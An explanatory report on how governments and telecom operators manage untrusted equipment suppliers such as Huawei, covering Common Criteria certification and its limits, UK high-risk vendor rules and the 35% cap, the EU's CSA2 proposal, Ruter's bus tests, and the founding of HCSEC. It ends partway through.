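# Managing untrusted suppliers of critical technology through ongoing verification

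## Suppliers that cannot be fully trusted, and what certificates can show

An untrusted supplier is a company that its customers cannot assume is honest, competent and free from outside pressure. Governments and the operators of critical services, such as telephone networks and power grids, often depend on such companies because few countries can make all the electronics they need. Schneier (2018), in *Supply-Chain Security*, ruled out American-only manufacture as a remedy because people from dozens of countries work on any phone or cloud system, and any of them could subvert it if their government demanded it. Ongoing verification is one way to manage this dependence. Independent examiners keep checking the supplier's products, processes and claims for as long as anyone relies on them, while the operator limits the harm the equipment could do. Much of the experience with this approach comes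 from telecommunications, and governments now have reason to ask how far it applies to the companies that build AI models.

Suppose a telephone company needs new equipment for its mobile network. Its longtime supplier offers a good product at a good price, but has its headquarters in a country whose government might pressure the supplier. Switching would be slow and expensive. GSMA, an industry group for mobile operators, estimates that removing high-risk vendors (suppliers under formal government restrictions) from Europe's networks would cost €30 billion to €40 billion, according to an article on the legal news site Mondaq. It also expects equipment prices to rise by about a quarter as fewer makers compete. GSMA represents the companies that would pay, so the estimate deserves some suspicion. The evidence that switching would be slow is stronger, since a proposal the European Commission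 published in January 2026 would give operators roughly three years to remove such equipment from the core of their networks. During that time, the old equipment would still carry calls and receive software updates from the supplier the operator is trying to leave.

### Malice, compulsion and poor engineering

People who distrust a supplier may have quite different worries, and evidence that would settle one often has no bearing on another.

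Malice means that the supplier itself intends to work against its customers or their regulators. Volkswagen, for example, fitted diesel cars with electronics that cut emissions when they detected a test. In ordinary driving, the engines emitted up to 40 times the nitrogen oxides that American rules allowed. The fraud was discovered by measuring how the engines behaved, not by analysing the chip. An examiner who suspects malice therefore looks for concealment, such as functions missing from the documentation or behaviour that changes outside the laboratory, and learns little from tests that the supplier can predict.

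A government can compel a supplier to compromise its products even if the supplier has no bad intent. Schneier (2019), in *Supply-Chain Security and Trust*, described the fear that the Chinese government could require Huawei to put back doors (hidden means of access) into the routers it sells abroad, and use them to eavesdrop or, in wartime, to seize control. The company's engineers may be honest and its current product clean, but a later order could reach the equipment through a routine security update. The useful evidence therefore concerns the law of the supplier's home country, who owns and controls the company, who can send updates, and whether the operator can inspect or refuse them. Testing the current software provides very little information about these factors, even if the result is perfect.

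Poor engineering can make a supplier untrustworthy even without malicious intent or government involvement. Careless code leaves openings for every attacker, including states with no connection to the supplier. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019), which concerns a British centre for examining Huawei's products, reported that the company's approach to software development significantly increased risk to operators. Poor engineering is the easiest of the three grounds for distrust to investigate, because examiners can read the code, see how the supplier builds it, count flaws, and check whether old mistakes return after a repair.

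The grounds for distrust overlap in practice. A competent saboteur would disguise a back door as an ordinary programming error, and in badly written code an examiner may be unable to tell the two apart. Better engineering would therefore help address suspicions of malice, but it would not change who can give the supplier orders.

### Five terms and one router

Suppose the telephone company is thinking of buying a router, a machine that directs traffic through the network, with version 4.2 of the maker's software. In an evaluation, a laboratory tests the router against written criteria. An authority may then issue a certification, which is a finding, made on one date, that version 4.2 meets a stated standard.

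Assurance is a degree of justified confidence that a claim about the router is true, such as that it denies access to anyone without an administrator's password. Common Criteria (2022), an edition of the main international standard for evaluating IT security, defines assurance more narrowly, as grounds for confidence that a product meets its security requirements. A certificate adds to the operator's assurance, and so would reading the source code or seeing a record of prompt repairs.

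Mitigation makes harm less likely or less severe while the router stays in use. The operator might encrypt calls before they reach the router, or keep another maker's router ready to take over. Monitoring means checking which addresses the running router contacts, who logs in, and whether its settings have changed. It can detect misbehaviour as it happens, but not a hidden function that nobody has yet triggered. An operator can sensibly use an uncertified router with strong mitigations, or refuse a certified one where a single failure would cut off a city.

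### How a Common Criteria certificate comes about

*Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) describes a process in which the maker produces the evidence, a private laboratory evaluates the product, and a national authority reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. More than thirty countries accept the certificate under a mutual recognition arrangement.

The maker starts by writing a Security Target, which draws a boundary around the part of the product under evaluation and lists the security functions the maker claims for it. The laboratory examines only what the Security Target covers, as Patel (2026), a former evaluator at an American laboratory, stresses in *SoK*, a survey of how such evaluations go wrong. A router can earn its certificate even if its most popular feature is outside the boundary. Working groups have also written Protection Profiles, which are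 templates of requirements for common types of product, such as firewalls.

Next the evaluator unpacks the router and follows the maker's instructions to put it in the evaluated configuration, the exact settings to which the result will apply. The evaluator then tests each requirement in turn. If the Security Target lists twelve encryption options, the evaluator tries each one and may find that the router accepts only nine. The evaluator also searches public sources for known flaws in the product and tries to exploit any weakness the search suggests. The overall verdict is pass or fail. The authority publishes the Security Target and a certification report, but the laboratory's full technical report is not made public.

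Many certificates also carry an Evaluation Assurance Level, from EAL1 to EAL7. The level measures how much evidence the maker had to produce and how thoroughly the evaluators examined the product, so a product that claims few protections can still have a high level. The United States has dropped these levels and now requires every product in a category to match the same Protection Profile, with nothing added or left out.

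When a maker updates a certified product, for example from version 1.0 to 1.0.1, the certificate no longer applies to what the customer is running, as CCUF's *What happens when a certified product changes?*, a guide from a Common Criteria users' forum, explains. CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021) sets out a procedure for handling such changes in all the participating countries. The maker analyzes how the change affects security and sends the analysis to the authority that issued the certificate. If the authority agrees that the effect is minor, it adds the new version to the certificate's listing, which is called maintenance. If the effect is major, a laboratory must evaluate the changed product, reusing earlier results where it can, and the authority issues a new certificate. CSEC's *Assurance Continuity* (2025), the Swedish scheme's procedure, follows a February 2024 edition of the rules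 and retains both maintenance and re-evaluation.

Maintenance deals only with changes to the product and gives no assurance against attack methods discovered since the original certificate. For that assurance, the sponsor has to request a re-assessment, in which the laboratory repeats the vulnerability analysis on the unchanged product.

All this takes time, and attackers can act before it is finished. According to Patel, on the day a security patch comes out, an operator must either install it and leave the certified version or keep running code with a publicly known hole.

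### What a certificate leaves open

Even without an update, a product in use tends to end up configured differently from the version that was certified. The instructions for reaching the evaluated configuration are usually in a separate supplement, and Patel reports that administrators can run a certified product for years without knowing the supplement exists. Some settings are lost at the first reboot, and others are lost when an engineer turns on an old encryption option for one customer and never turns it off. None of these changes triggers an alert. Patel's first-hand experience comes from one laboratory between 2019 and 2021, and the survey gives no estimate of how often each failure occurs, but the mechanisms follow from how the scheme works.

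The tests check listed requirements one at a time, so they can miss a fault that appears only when two functions interact. In evaluations that use Protection Profiles, the search for vulnerabilities assumes an attacker with limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge, who is much weaker than a foreign intelligence service. Deeper evaluations assume a stronger attacker but still miss flaws. For example, researchers found that Infineon chips that had passed at high assurance levels contained a flaw, known as ROCA, that let an attacker recover private keys.

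Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, tried to measure the problem across the whole scheme. They collected the records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates and wrote software to match the products to the main American database of publicly known flaws. They found at least one flaw for 362 products, and about 59% of the flaws became public after the certification date. The true number of affected products is surely higher, because the software could match only 684 certificates to any product entry in the database, and smartcard makers seldom report flaws there. The team also read 25 maintenance updates for products with known flaws. One update left a vulnerable feature in place and amended the manual so that the feature would stay switched off. Another, issued three years after certification, fixed three flaws that were already public before the product was certified.

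The records also do not reliably show who is at risk when a flaw surfaces. In June 2017, EU member states received a notice about ROCA that named two affected products. Janovsky and colleagues traced those products to their chips, and the chips to more than a hundred other certificates. These did not include Estonia's identity cards, which used a different certified chip with the same faulty software library. The Estonian government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before elections in which citizens could vote online with those cards.

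A hidden function poses a harder problem than any of these. Suppose a router gives an outsider access when it receives one particular 128-bit number, and behaves correctly on every other. There are 2^128 such numbers, or about 3.4 × 10^38, so a laboratory testing a billion per second would need about 10^22 years to try them all. Evaluators have a better chance of finding the function by reading the source code. But computer scientists have proved that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever do some particular harmful thing, and the tools that turn source code into a running program can add code that does not appear in the source. A pass therefore shows that the evaluators did not find a hidden function, and the assurance it gives depends on how well they could have found one.

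An even more basic difficulty with an untrusted supplier is that Common Criteria treats the maker as a partner. The maker writes the Security Target and the instructions, and chooses and pays the laboratory. If a test requires the router to fail in a way that nobody can cause from outside, the maker may supply a special test version, so the laboratory examines something slightly different from what customers receive. The maker also writes the analysis that decides whether an update counts as minor. CCDB states the premise that authorities have "an appropriate level of trust in the developer" and in the evidence the developer supplies. That premise is reasonable when maker and customer are defending the router against a third party, but when the maker is the suspected threat, it assumes the trustworthiness that is in question. The evaluation also reveals little about whether the maker could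 be compelled to act against customers, because it covers the product and how the maker develops it, not who could give the maker orders.

### What certificates are good for

Certificates are still useful. An evaluation costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and takes months or years, but the maker pays for it once and buyers in more than thirty countries can use the result. A telephone company could not take apart every product it buys, and a permanent team of examiners for each supplier would cost far more than certification.

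Certificates also let a buyer compare products. Two firewalls that match the same Protection Profile have met the same requirements under the same method, whoever made them. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), the current edition of the standard, states that its purpose is to allow such comparisons, but warns that a result is meaningful only for the properties the evaluators examined and the methods they used.

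Certificates mainly set a minimum standard, for trusted suppliers as well as untrusted ones. Trusted suppliers also claim functions their products lack and ship old libraries with known vulnerabilities. Routine tests catch much of this. Patel judges that the search of public sources reliably finds flaws inherited from components, provided the supplier has given the laboratory an honest component list.

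There is also some statistical support. Janovsky and colleagues found that products with higher assurance levels tended to have less severe flaws, with a rank correlation of −0.28 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relation and 0 none), but practically no relation between the level and the number of flaws. The analysis excludes smartcards, and it cannot separate the effect of evaluation from the habits of the companies that volunteer for it, since a maker willing to undergo a stricter evaluation may well write better code anyway. Still, the finding on severity is consistent with evaluation doing some good, and it concerns poor engineering, the reason for distrust that certificates address best.

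### Excluding, certifying, or keeping and managing

A government or operator that doubts a supplier has three basic responses.

Excluding a supplier makes most sense when the trouble lies in who controls the company, because no product test will change that. Under the European Commission's 2026 proposal, according to Mondaq, the Commission could list a supplier as high-risk because of where it is established or who owns it, even if its products have no technical fault. Authorities would then have to withdraw any European cybersecurity certificate the supplier held. Exclusion assumes that other suppliers exist, are safer, and can meet the extra demand. If only two remain, the operator has replaced one dependence with another. Exclusion also assumes that the network can operate safely during the years of replacement.

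A buyer can rely on certification and accept any supplier whose products pass. This assumes that the supplier is honest enough for its evidence to be trusted, that the tests look for the relevant dangers, and that the product in use stays close to the one tested. Certification may be enough for office printers, but all three assumptions are in doubt for the core of a national telephone network when a foreign state might direct the supplier.

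A country can also keep using an untrusted supplier and manage the risk, as the UK did for years with Huawei. The operator restricts where the equipment can go, has independent experts examine each new version, and revises its decisions based on their findings. This approach relies less on the supplier's trustworthiness than certification does, but it requires much more from everyone else. The examiners need deep access and rare skills. The mitigations must work even if the equipment is turned against its users, and the supplier must fix the problems the examiners find. Someone must also be prepared to act on a bad report, even if that means removing equipment used across the whole country.

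## Deciding what an untrusted supplier may provide and containing its equipment

A government that keeps an untrusted supplier has to decide what the supplier's equipment may be used for. Operators then have to build their networks to limit the harm it can do. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, had for years advised telephone companies on this privately when they asked. It published the advice for the whole industry (NCSC, 2020) because companies were already building 5G and full-fibre networks and could not wait for a law.

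### How the UK identifies a high-risk vendor

The NCSC considers the vendor's presence in British and other networks, the quality and openness of its engineering, its past behaviour, and whether it can keep supplying its customers. It also looks at who owns the vendor and where it operates. It asks how much formal or informal influence the home state has over the company, whether that state could mount cyber attacks on the UK, and whether its security laws could force the company to act in ways that conflict with British law.

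The list is not exhaustive and has no weights or scores, so an operator cannot work out alone whether a vendor is high-risk, and the NCSC has a lot of discretion. The NCSC asks operators to contact it before they bring in a new vendor, and warns them not to assume that every high-risk vendor is Chinese. A points system would be more predictable, but a supplier could rearrange its ownership to score just under the threshold.

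Huawei fitted the description in several ways. It already had a large share of the British market. A 2017 Chinese law could oblige it to act against the UK, and the NCSC judged that the Chinese state had attacked British interests online and would continue to do so. American sanctions threatened the supply and reliability of Huawei's products. The NCSC also rated its engineering as poor and its processes as opaque, the only two of these problems that Huawei could have fixed itself.

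### Core, edge and the 35% cap

A high-risk vendor could still sell equipment in the UK under this advice. The NCSC excluded such vendors from the parts of the network where it thought nobody could manage the risk, and limited the amount of their equipment elsewhere.

The core of a mobile network consists of the central systems that check subscribers' identities, direct calls and data, and calculate charges. The NCSC advised operators to keep high-risk vendors out of the core, the systems that manage and monitor the network, the gateways to the internet and other networks, and the equipment that carries out lawful wiretaps. A vendor in control of these could reach every customer at once and might be able to hide its actions from the operator. The only exception was for equipment that the vendor's permitted products cannot work without.

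The access network consists of the base stations and fibre lines that connect customers to the core. Each base station serves only its own neighbourhood, so a bad one does less damage, and the NCSC allowed limited use of high-risk vendors' equipment in this part of the network. It still excluded the equipment from certain sites that matter to national security. The UK government gave nuclear sites and military bases as examples. The NCSC also excluded the equipment from networks that run government operations or safety systems. Government departments could still send their own traffic over a public network containing the equipment, because they secure that traffic independently of the network.

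The NCSC capped the vendor's share of the rest of the access network at 35%. In 5G, the cap applies to both the number of an operator's base station sites nationally and the operator's expected traffic. In full-fibre networks, the vendor may serve at most 35% of the premises the network passes. The NCSC set no cap for 4G, where it had always told operators to use two vendors and expected a split of about half each.

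Suppose an operator called Northline has 20,000 5G sites. Its 4,000 city sites each carry 3 terabytes of data a day, and its 16,000 country sites each carry half a terabyte, for a total of 20,000 terabytes a day. Under a 35% cap on both sites and traffic, the high-risk vendor may supply at most 7,000 sites, and its equipment may carry at most 7,000 terabytes a day.

| Where Northline puts the vendor's equipment | Share of sites | Share of traffic | Within the cap? |
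|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,000 city sites | 20% | 60% | No |
| 2,300 city sites | 11.5% | 34.5% | Yes |
| 7,000 country sites | 35% | 17.5% | Yes |
| 1,400 city sites and 5,600 country sites | 35% | 35% | Yes |

With only a limit on sites, Northline could have given the vendor every city in the country. The traffic limit prevents that, but it also requires Northline to keep checking the vendor's share of traffic. If Northline chooses the 2,300 city sites and city traffic then grows by a fifth while rural traffic stays the same, that share rises to about 37%, which is over the cap even though Northline has installed nothing more.

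The cap limits how much of Northline's service would fail if all the vendor's equipment failed at once, but not where. The 7,000 country sites could all be in one region, which would then lose most of its coverage. The cap also applies to each network separately, so if every operator used the same vendor up to the limit, rival networks might fail in some of the same places. It does little against eavesdropping, since a spy who wants one official's calls may need only the base station near that official's home. The NCSC described 35% as a balance between the danger from the vendor and the need for several suppliers in the market, but published no calculation to justify 35% over 25% or 45%.

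The NCSC also said that operators should never have two high-risk vendors in the same network, because it did not believe anyone could manage the risk of both. Operators should use one only if the NCSC had designed and was overseeing a plan to reduce the risks of that particular vendor. Huawei was the only high-risk vendor with such a plan, and the evaluation centre that examined its products was an essential part of the plan. The NCSC thought operators above the limits could get below them within three years.

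### The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021

None of this advice was binding. The government said in a document published by the UK Parliament that it would seek to introduce a law before the summer recess of 2020. The Telecommunications (Security) Act passed in November 2021. It places duties on operators, whoever their suppliers are, and gives ministers powers over particular vendors.

Under the Act, an operator must identify how someone could compromise its network, reduce those risks, and prepare for the compromises it fails to prevent. When a serious compromise occurs, the operator must limit the damage and inform Ofcom, the communications regulator. Regulations made in 2022 add more specific duties, such as having a written plan for keeping the network running if a supplier stops supplying. Ofcom can fine an operator up to 10% of its relevant turnover, or up to £100,000 a day while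 a failure to comply continues.

A code of practice, first issued in December 2022, describes how operators can meet these duties. It groups operators by turnover and sets the earliest deadlines, from March 2024 to March 2028, for those with £1 billion a year or more. An operator may depart from the code, but Ofcom can ask it to explain why, and both Ofcom and the courts take the code into account. Operators can therefore use a better method if they find one, though those with few security specialists will probably follow the code.

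The powers over vendors work in two stages. A minister can first designate a vendor if national security requires it. The Act lists matters the minister may consider, which resemble the NCSC's criteria: the quality of the goods, how far British networks use them, who owns the vendor, and whether a foreign state could influence it. Designation does not bind operators until the minister also gives them a direction, which can forbid new purchases, restrict where the equipment goes, or require its removal, as the government did with Huawei's 5G equipment in October 2022. The direction must be proportionate, and the minister must consult the vendor and the operators where that is reasonably practicable. Because the limits are in the direction and not in the Act, a government can tighten or relax them as evidence arrives, without going back to Parliament. It can also do so for political reasons,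 and may withhold its reasoning on grounds of national security.

Most vendors will never be designated, so operators have to judge them for themselves. In 2022 the NCSC published a method for doing this, the Vendor Security Assessment, which the code of practice includes as an annex. The operator starts with the vendor's declaration of how it builds and supports its products. The operator then makes spot checks, for example by picking one software release and asking for evidence that the engineers followed the declared process. It also considers laboratory tests of the equipment and the vendor's record of handling past flaws. The criteria include how long the vendor supports each product, how it protects the computers on which it writes its code, whether it digitally signs its updates, and how it deals with reports of flaws.

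Unlike Common Criteria, this method lets the customer ask the questions, and they can cover the company's practices as well as one version of one product. A large operator can insist on answers, but a small one may have to accept what the vendor offers. The method deals mainly with poor engineering, and the UK separately judges the danger that a foreign government will give the vendor orders.

### The European Union's attempt at a binding rule

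The EU also began with advice. In January 2020, its member states agreed the 5G Toolbox, a voluntary list of eight strategic and eleven technical measures. Each government was to assess the risk from suppliers, keep high-risk ones out of sensitive parts of the network where necessary, and ensure that operators did not depend on one supplier. Mondaq reports that, by most accounts, fewer than half of the member states acted on it. *European Strategic Formulation on Tech Security vis-à-vis China* (Wang, 2026) puts the decline of Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese maker, at only 5–10% in Europe since 2020. Over the same period, Nokia and Ericsson lost two-thirds of their market share in China.

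Uptake may be low because some governments considered the same evidence and decided that the risk did not justify the cost. A binding law would overrule their judgement. Other governments may simply be delaying, and a binding law would make them act.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as CSA2, would create binding law by revising the EU's Cybersecurity Act. Under the January 2026 draft, the process starts with a joint assessment of a supply chain, such as the one for mobile networks. The Commission could then designate a foreign country as a cybersecurity concern. It would consider, among other things, whether the country makes companies report software flaws to the state before anyone is known to have exploited them (China has done so since 2021), whether independent courts could correct such practices, and whether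 attackers operate from its territory. Next, the Commission would list suppliers established in that country or controlled from it. It could also list a supplier for failing to answer questions about its ownership. Operators would have to remove listed suppliers' products from key parts of their networks, and could face fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover if they did not.

Besides losing sales to telephone companies, listed suppliers would lose any European cybersecurity certificate they hold. They could not apply for a new one, help write European cybersecurity standards, or bid for public contracts to supply key equipment. Mondaq objects that two suppliers with equally secure products could then be treated quite differently. This objection is good if the worry is poor engineering, but much weaker if the worry is that a foreign government could give a supplier orders. The loss of expertise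 is a more practical problem. ETSI, a standards body with more than 900 member organisations, fears that the proposal would prevent capable engineers from helping to write standards.

The draft includes an exemption process that resembles ongoing verification. A supplier from a designated country could apply if it had clear evidence that its safeguards would prevent undue interference by its home state. The Commission could grant the exemption for a limited time, require regular outside audits, and withdraw the exemption if the facts changed. But the supplier would have to ensure "the absence of any possible exercise of undue interference", and it is hard to see how any company could show that about its own government. An audit can confirm that a safeguard is in place, but it is much harder to establish whether the safeguard would survive a secret order from the state.

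### Where CSA2 stands

In the last week of November 2026, member states reportedly dropped the power to designate countries. *ΕΕ* (2026), an article in the Greek financial newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, attributes the news to Politico, as do other accounts. *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security* (Kitson, 2026) also describes the change as reported, so the evidence is one news organisation's account. The governments feared Chinese retaliation. The Netherlands had asked the EU, in its comments on the bill, to consider possible reprisals, and MOFCOM, China's commerce ministry, had complained in April that the idea of "non-technical risk" was subjective and arbitrary.

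The EU could still ban individual companies under the revised approach, and officials would still consider risks from foreign states when assessing each sector. This is close to the UK's approach, in which the NCSC treats a vendor's home country as one factor in judging the vendor. But EU officials would have to make a case against each company. They would be less likely to restrict a harmless firm because of where it is based, but would take longer to deal with a new supplier or a renamed subsidiary. Much of the January text would also need rewriting, because it defined most high-risk suppliers by their connection to a designated country. It did have a separate emergency route for banning a single company, without designating a country, when at least three member states were at risk.

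CSA2 is still a proposal, and its final text has yet to go through the legislative procedure, according to *Страны ЕС отказались от идеи объявлять целые государства киберугрозой* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. Governments also dispute the deadline for removing equipment. The Commission proposed giving mobile operators at most 36 months from the publication of the list of high-risk suppliers. A draft by EU governments, seen by Reuters, would instead make the period depend on the level of risk, the state of the network and the alternatives available, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*.

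The deadline strongly affects cost, which is the operators' main objection. GSMA's estimate of that cost covers fixed and transport networks as well as mobile ones, and Mondaq expects operators to pass part of it on to their customers. But operators eventually replace their equipment anyway. Suppose Northline has 7,000 sites with the vendor's equipment, that the equipment lasts nine years, and that its ages are evenly spread. About 2,300 sites would need new equipment within three years anyway, so a three-year deadline would force Northline to scrap working equipment at the other 4,700. With a six-year deadline, it would scrap working equipment at only 2,300. The longer deadline adds three years of exposure, and whether that is acceptable depends on how well Northline can contain the equipment in the meantime.

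### What Ruter found in its buses

CSA2 would also let the Commission order operators to contain equipment they keep. The Commission could require them to divide up their networks, disable remote access, monitor traffic or buy from more suppliers, and operators that failed to comply could be fined up to 2% of turnover. Operators can take all of these measures without an order, and a Norwegian bus authority recently took some of them.

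Ruter runs public transport in Oslo and the surrounding county of Akershus. In the summer of 2025, it tested two electric buses inside a mountain: a new one from the Chinese maker Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch maker VDL. A photograph in Newsday dates the Yutong test to 14 August. The site was a disused mine, which kept out mobile signals and other interference, according to electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025).

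Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the buses' cameras had no internet connection, so they could not send pictures to anyone. However, the Yutong bus had a Romanian SIM card that gave the maker direct access to update its software and diagnose faults. This access extended to the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could, in theory, stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus did not pose this risk because it could not receive software over the air.

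Ruter tested one Yutong bus and found a possible means of interference, but its account gives no instance of Yutong misusing it. Some newspapers overstated the finding. As electrive points out, a German outlet claimed the test had shown that 850 buses in Norway could be remotely controlled from China. According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, Yutong said that it updates buses only with the operator's approval, and that the updates affect comfort, displays and diagnostics but not the control of the vehicle. Both accounts could be true, since Ruter was describing what the connection can reach and Yutong what it uses the connection for. If the fear is that a government might compel Yutong to interfere with the buses, Ruter's finding matters more, because Yutong might not be free to keep its promise.

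### Limiting what the equipment can reach and do

Containment usually starts with separating networks. The operator works out which connections each machine needs and blocks the rest. One of Northline's base stations needs to reach its management system and certain machines in the core, but not the customer database or an unknown address abroad. Northline therefore puts firewalls between the base station and the rest of the network, preferably from a different maker. The Yutong bus was fairly easy to separate. Ruter found that the bus's systems had few links to one another and only one connection to the outside, and began developing firewalls to keep control local. Ruter expects later buses, with more driver assistance, to be harder to separate, and wants requirements in place before they arrive.

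Separation makes it much harder for problems in one machine to spread, and it blocks commands sent over routes the operator has closed. It cannot stop a machine from doing its own job badly. A base station can still drop calls and copy any unencrypted traffic that passes through it. The operator also cannot seal a base station off from strangers, because it has to accept signals from any phone in range. If its software contains a hidden function triggered by a secret number, an attacker might send that number from a nearby phone. The operator also has to find every outside connection, because a second, undocumented modem in a bus would bypass the firewall on the first.

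Firewalls have to let some outsiders through, because suppliers repair complicated equipment remotely. Their engineers often use privileged accounts, which can change settings, create users and delete logs. A careful operator keeps the remote connection switched off until there is a fault to fix, then opens a session for a named engineer, on one machine, for perhaps two hours, and closes it afterwards. The engineer connects through a computer that the operator owns, which records every command. Yutong, by contrast, had a permanent connection to each bus. A rule requiring Yutong to ask first would protect Ruter only if Ruter's own equipment enforced it.

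These controls stop the supplier from connecting whenever it likes, and they make stolen passwords less useful. They do not stop an engineer from doing harm during an approved session, and the employee watching may not understand the commands well enough to object. The controls are also weakest in an emergency, because few managers will make the supplier's best engineer wait for approval during a major outage. If the supplier runs part of the network on the operator's behalf, the operator may no longer have anyone who could take over. The NCSC advised operators that had bought such services from Huawei to have plans for moving away from them immediately, and to stop using them at once if they could not make such plans.

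Software updates also give a supplier access to the equipment. An operator cannot refuse them all, since many repair security flaws, but it can install them in stages. Northline might try an update on spare equipment in a laboratory, then on 20 sites, then on 200, waiting a week each time, before installing it on the rest. If the update proves faulty at the first 20 sites, the damage is limited to those 20 out of 7,000, and Northline goes back to the earlier version. Ruter is similarly delaying signals to the buses so that it can inspect an update before the bus receives it.

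Staging works well against mistakes and against sabotage that takes effect immediately, but a saboteur who knows that trials last two weeks can write code that activates after three. Inspecting an update may not help much either, because suppliers deliver software as machine instructions, which are much harder to understand than source code. A digital signature shows that an update came from the supplier and that nobody has altered it since, but the supplier can also sign a harmful update. Delaying updates also leaves known flaws open for longer. Ruter's experts found vulnerabilities in a Chinese update platform that serves Yutong and other companies. The platform's provider has since fixed them, but until then a criminal with no connection to Yutong or China might have been able to exploit them.

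An operator that has done all this can still lose every machine from one supplier at once, so it needs more than one supplier. If Yutong's buses stopped, the VDL buses would still run. But the remaining equipment needs spare capacity. Suppose Northline has given the vendor 1,400 city sites and 5,600 country sites, and all of them fail. The other 13,000 sites, which normally carry 13,000 terabytes a day, would face demand for 20,000, or 54% more. Some places would have no working site in range. Northline would do better to alternate the two suppliers' sites within each district, so that neighbouring sites' coverage overlaps, than to give each supplier its own region.

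Having several suppliers also makes it easier to drop one. But it doesn't protect the data that passes through the untrusted supplier's equipment, and it gives attackers more products to try to break into. Rival suppliers often use the same chips or software libraries, as happened with the Infineon flaw, so an operator with two suppliers may still have a single point of failure.

The last measure is to watch the traffic. An operator that cannot read an encrypted message can still see where it went, when, and how large it was. A base station that suddenly sends a large file to an address it has never contacted before deserves investigation. The sensors should be on equipment from another supplier, because a compromised machine's logs could omit malicious activity. Britain's 2022 regulations require operators to keep monitoring data for at least 13 months, so that investigators who learn of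 an attack late can still trace it.

Monitoring only helps if someone reacts in time. A command can shut down a bus or a base station in less than a second, and the alarm comes afterwards. Investigators also have to separate real alarms from false ones. If 7,000 base stations each make 10,000 connections a day, a detector that wrongly flags one connection in a million will raise 70 false alarms daily. A patient spy will also make the stolen data look like ordinary maintenance reports. To find a hidden function before anyone triggers it, the operator needs someone who can examine the supplier's code.

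## Setting up an evaluation centre: the UK's arrangement for Huawei

In the UK, Huawei employees examined the company's code. They worked at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, which Huawei owned and funded from its opening in November 2010. The government knowingly accepted this arrangement, then spent several years adding safeguards to it.

### From BT's contract to the 2010 agreement

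In 2003 BT, the UK's largest telephone company, invited bids for a £10 billion rebuilding of its network and told government officials that Huawei was interested. The Intelligence and Security Committee, the group of parliamentarians that oversees the intelligence agencies, describes the officials' response in *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013). They first concluded that the government had no legal power to block the contract. They later acknowledged that a 1984 law gave it that power, but using it might have harmed trade and diplomatic relations and cost hundreds of millions of pounds in compensation to BT. In March 2005 a government advisory body recommended that operators avoid equipment from untrusted suppliers. BT awarded Huawei the contract that December, and officials did not tell ministers about the security concerns until January 2006.

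BT then managed the risk itself, with GCHQ's help. It set up its own security teams, designed the network to limit what Huawei's equipment could reach, and put security terms in the contract. These measures covered only BT, and Huawei was soon selling to other operators. According to the UK Government's *Government Response to the Intelligence and Security Committee's Report of Session 2013-14* (2013), HCSEC was meant to extend similar protection to them. The government proposed the centre to Huawei in February 2010, and it opened nine months later under a written agreement.

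GCHQ wanted HCSEC mainly to examine updates, where it thought a saboteur was most likely to hide malicious code. For the first 16 months the centre could not do this properly because Huawei had never let both its product code and the platform code beneath it leave China. HCSEC downloaded the first platform code only in March 2012. British operators could also choose whether to use the centre, and only three of the five with Huawei equipment did.

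### The parliamentary criticism of 2013

The Committee had assumed that Huawei paid for the centre and GCHQ ran it. When it learned that Huawei employed the staff, it called the arrangement "self-policing" and recommended that GCHQ employ them instead. If that proved impossible, it wanted GCHQ to audit the centre's work and the government to help choose the staff.

GCHQ had defended staffing the centre with Huawei employees. It argued that Huawei's engineers in China would listen to colleagues more than to outside contractors, so the centre could get them to write better code. Employees could also use Huawei's internal database of faults, which the company almost never opened to outsiders. The Intelligence and Security Committee answered that better engineering would not protect the UK from flaws inserted on purpose. The database was also not completely closed to outsiders, and GCHQ, unlike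 most of them, was not a commercial rival.

The government asked the National Security Adviser, the prime minister's senior official on security, to decide the matter. The UK National Security Adviser's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013) supported GCHQ's position on who should employ the staff. Huawei had confidentiality agreements with hundreds of its own suppliers, which would make access harder for anyone outside the company. Taxpayers might also become liable for losses if GCHQ placed itself between Huawei and its customers. These practical arguments are reasonable, but they show only that an outside centre would have been harder to set up. The government could have made wider access a condition of selling in the UK.

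The review accepted most of the Committee's fallback position. It recommended that GCHQ lead the appointment of senior staff, that vetted auditors check the centre's independence every year, and that a new board supervise the centre. The Oversight Board first met in 2014, with a senior GCHQ official as chair and a Huawei executive as deputy chair. The head of the NCSC took over as chair after GCHQ set up the NCSC in 2016.

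### Who owns the centre and who pays for it

Huawei's British subsidiary owned HCSEC for its first ten years. This addressed the risk that examiners would be denied access, because the centre, as part of the company, could ask for code, fault records and engineers' time without negotiating a contract for each request. But the centre needed Huawei's permission to run itself. Its managing director controlled hiring, purchasing and spending under a Letter of Authority from Huawei's headquarters, which headquarters could withdraw or fail to renew.

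Huawei, whose equipment created the risk, also paid all the centre's costs, which spared taxpayers and operators the expense. Huawei could therefore weaken the centre by refusing money for staff or laboratories, without openly interfering in any test. GCHQ told the Committee that senior Huawei staff had sometimes pushed to reduce the cost of meeting the government's requirements.

Huawei does not seem to have underfunded the centre. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015* put the staff at 25 in 2014, and the company agreed to fund a larger building. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2016) reported a budget for 37 people. Huawei had strong commercial reasons to fund the centre well in those years, since it hoped that British approval would reassure other governments. A supplier with less to gain from approval might spend much less.

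### Who hires and vets the staff

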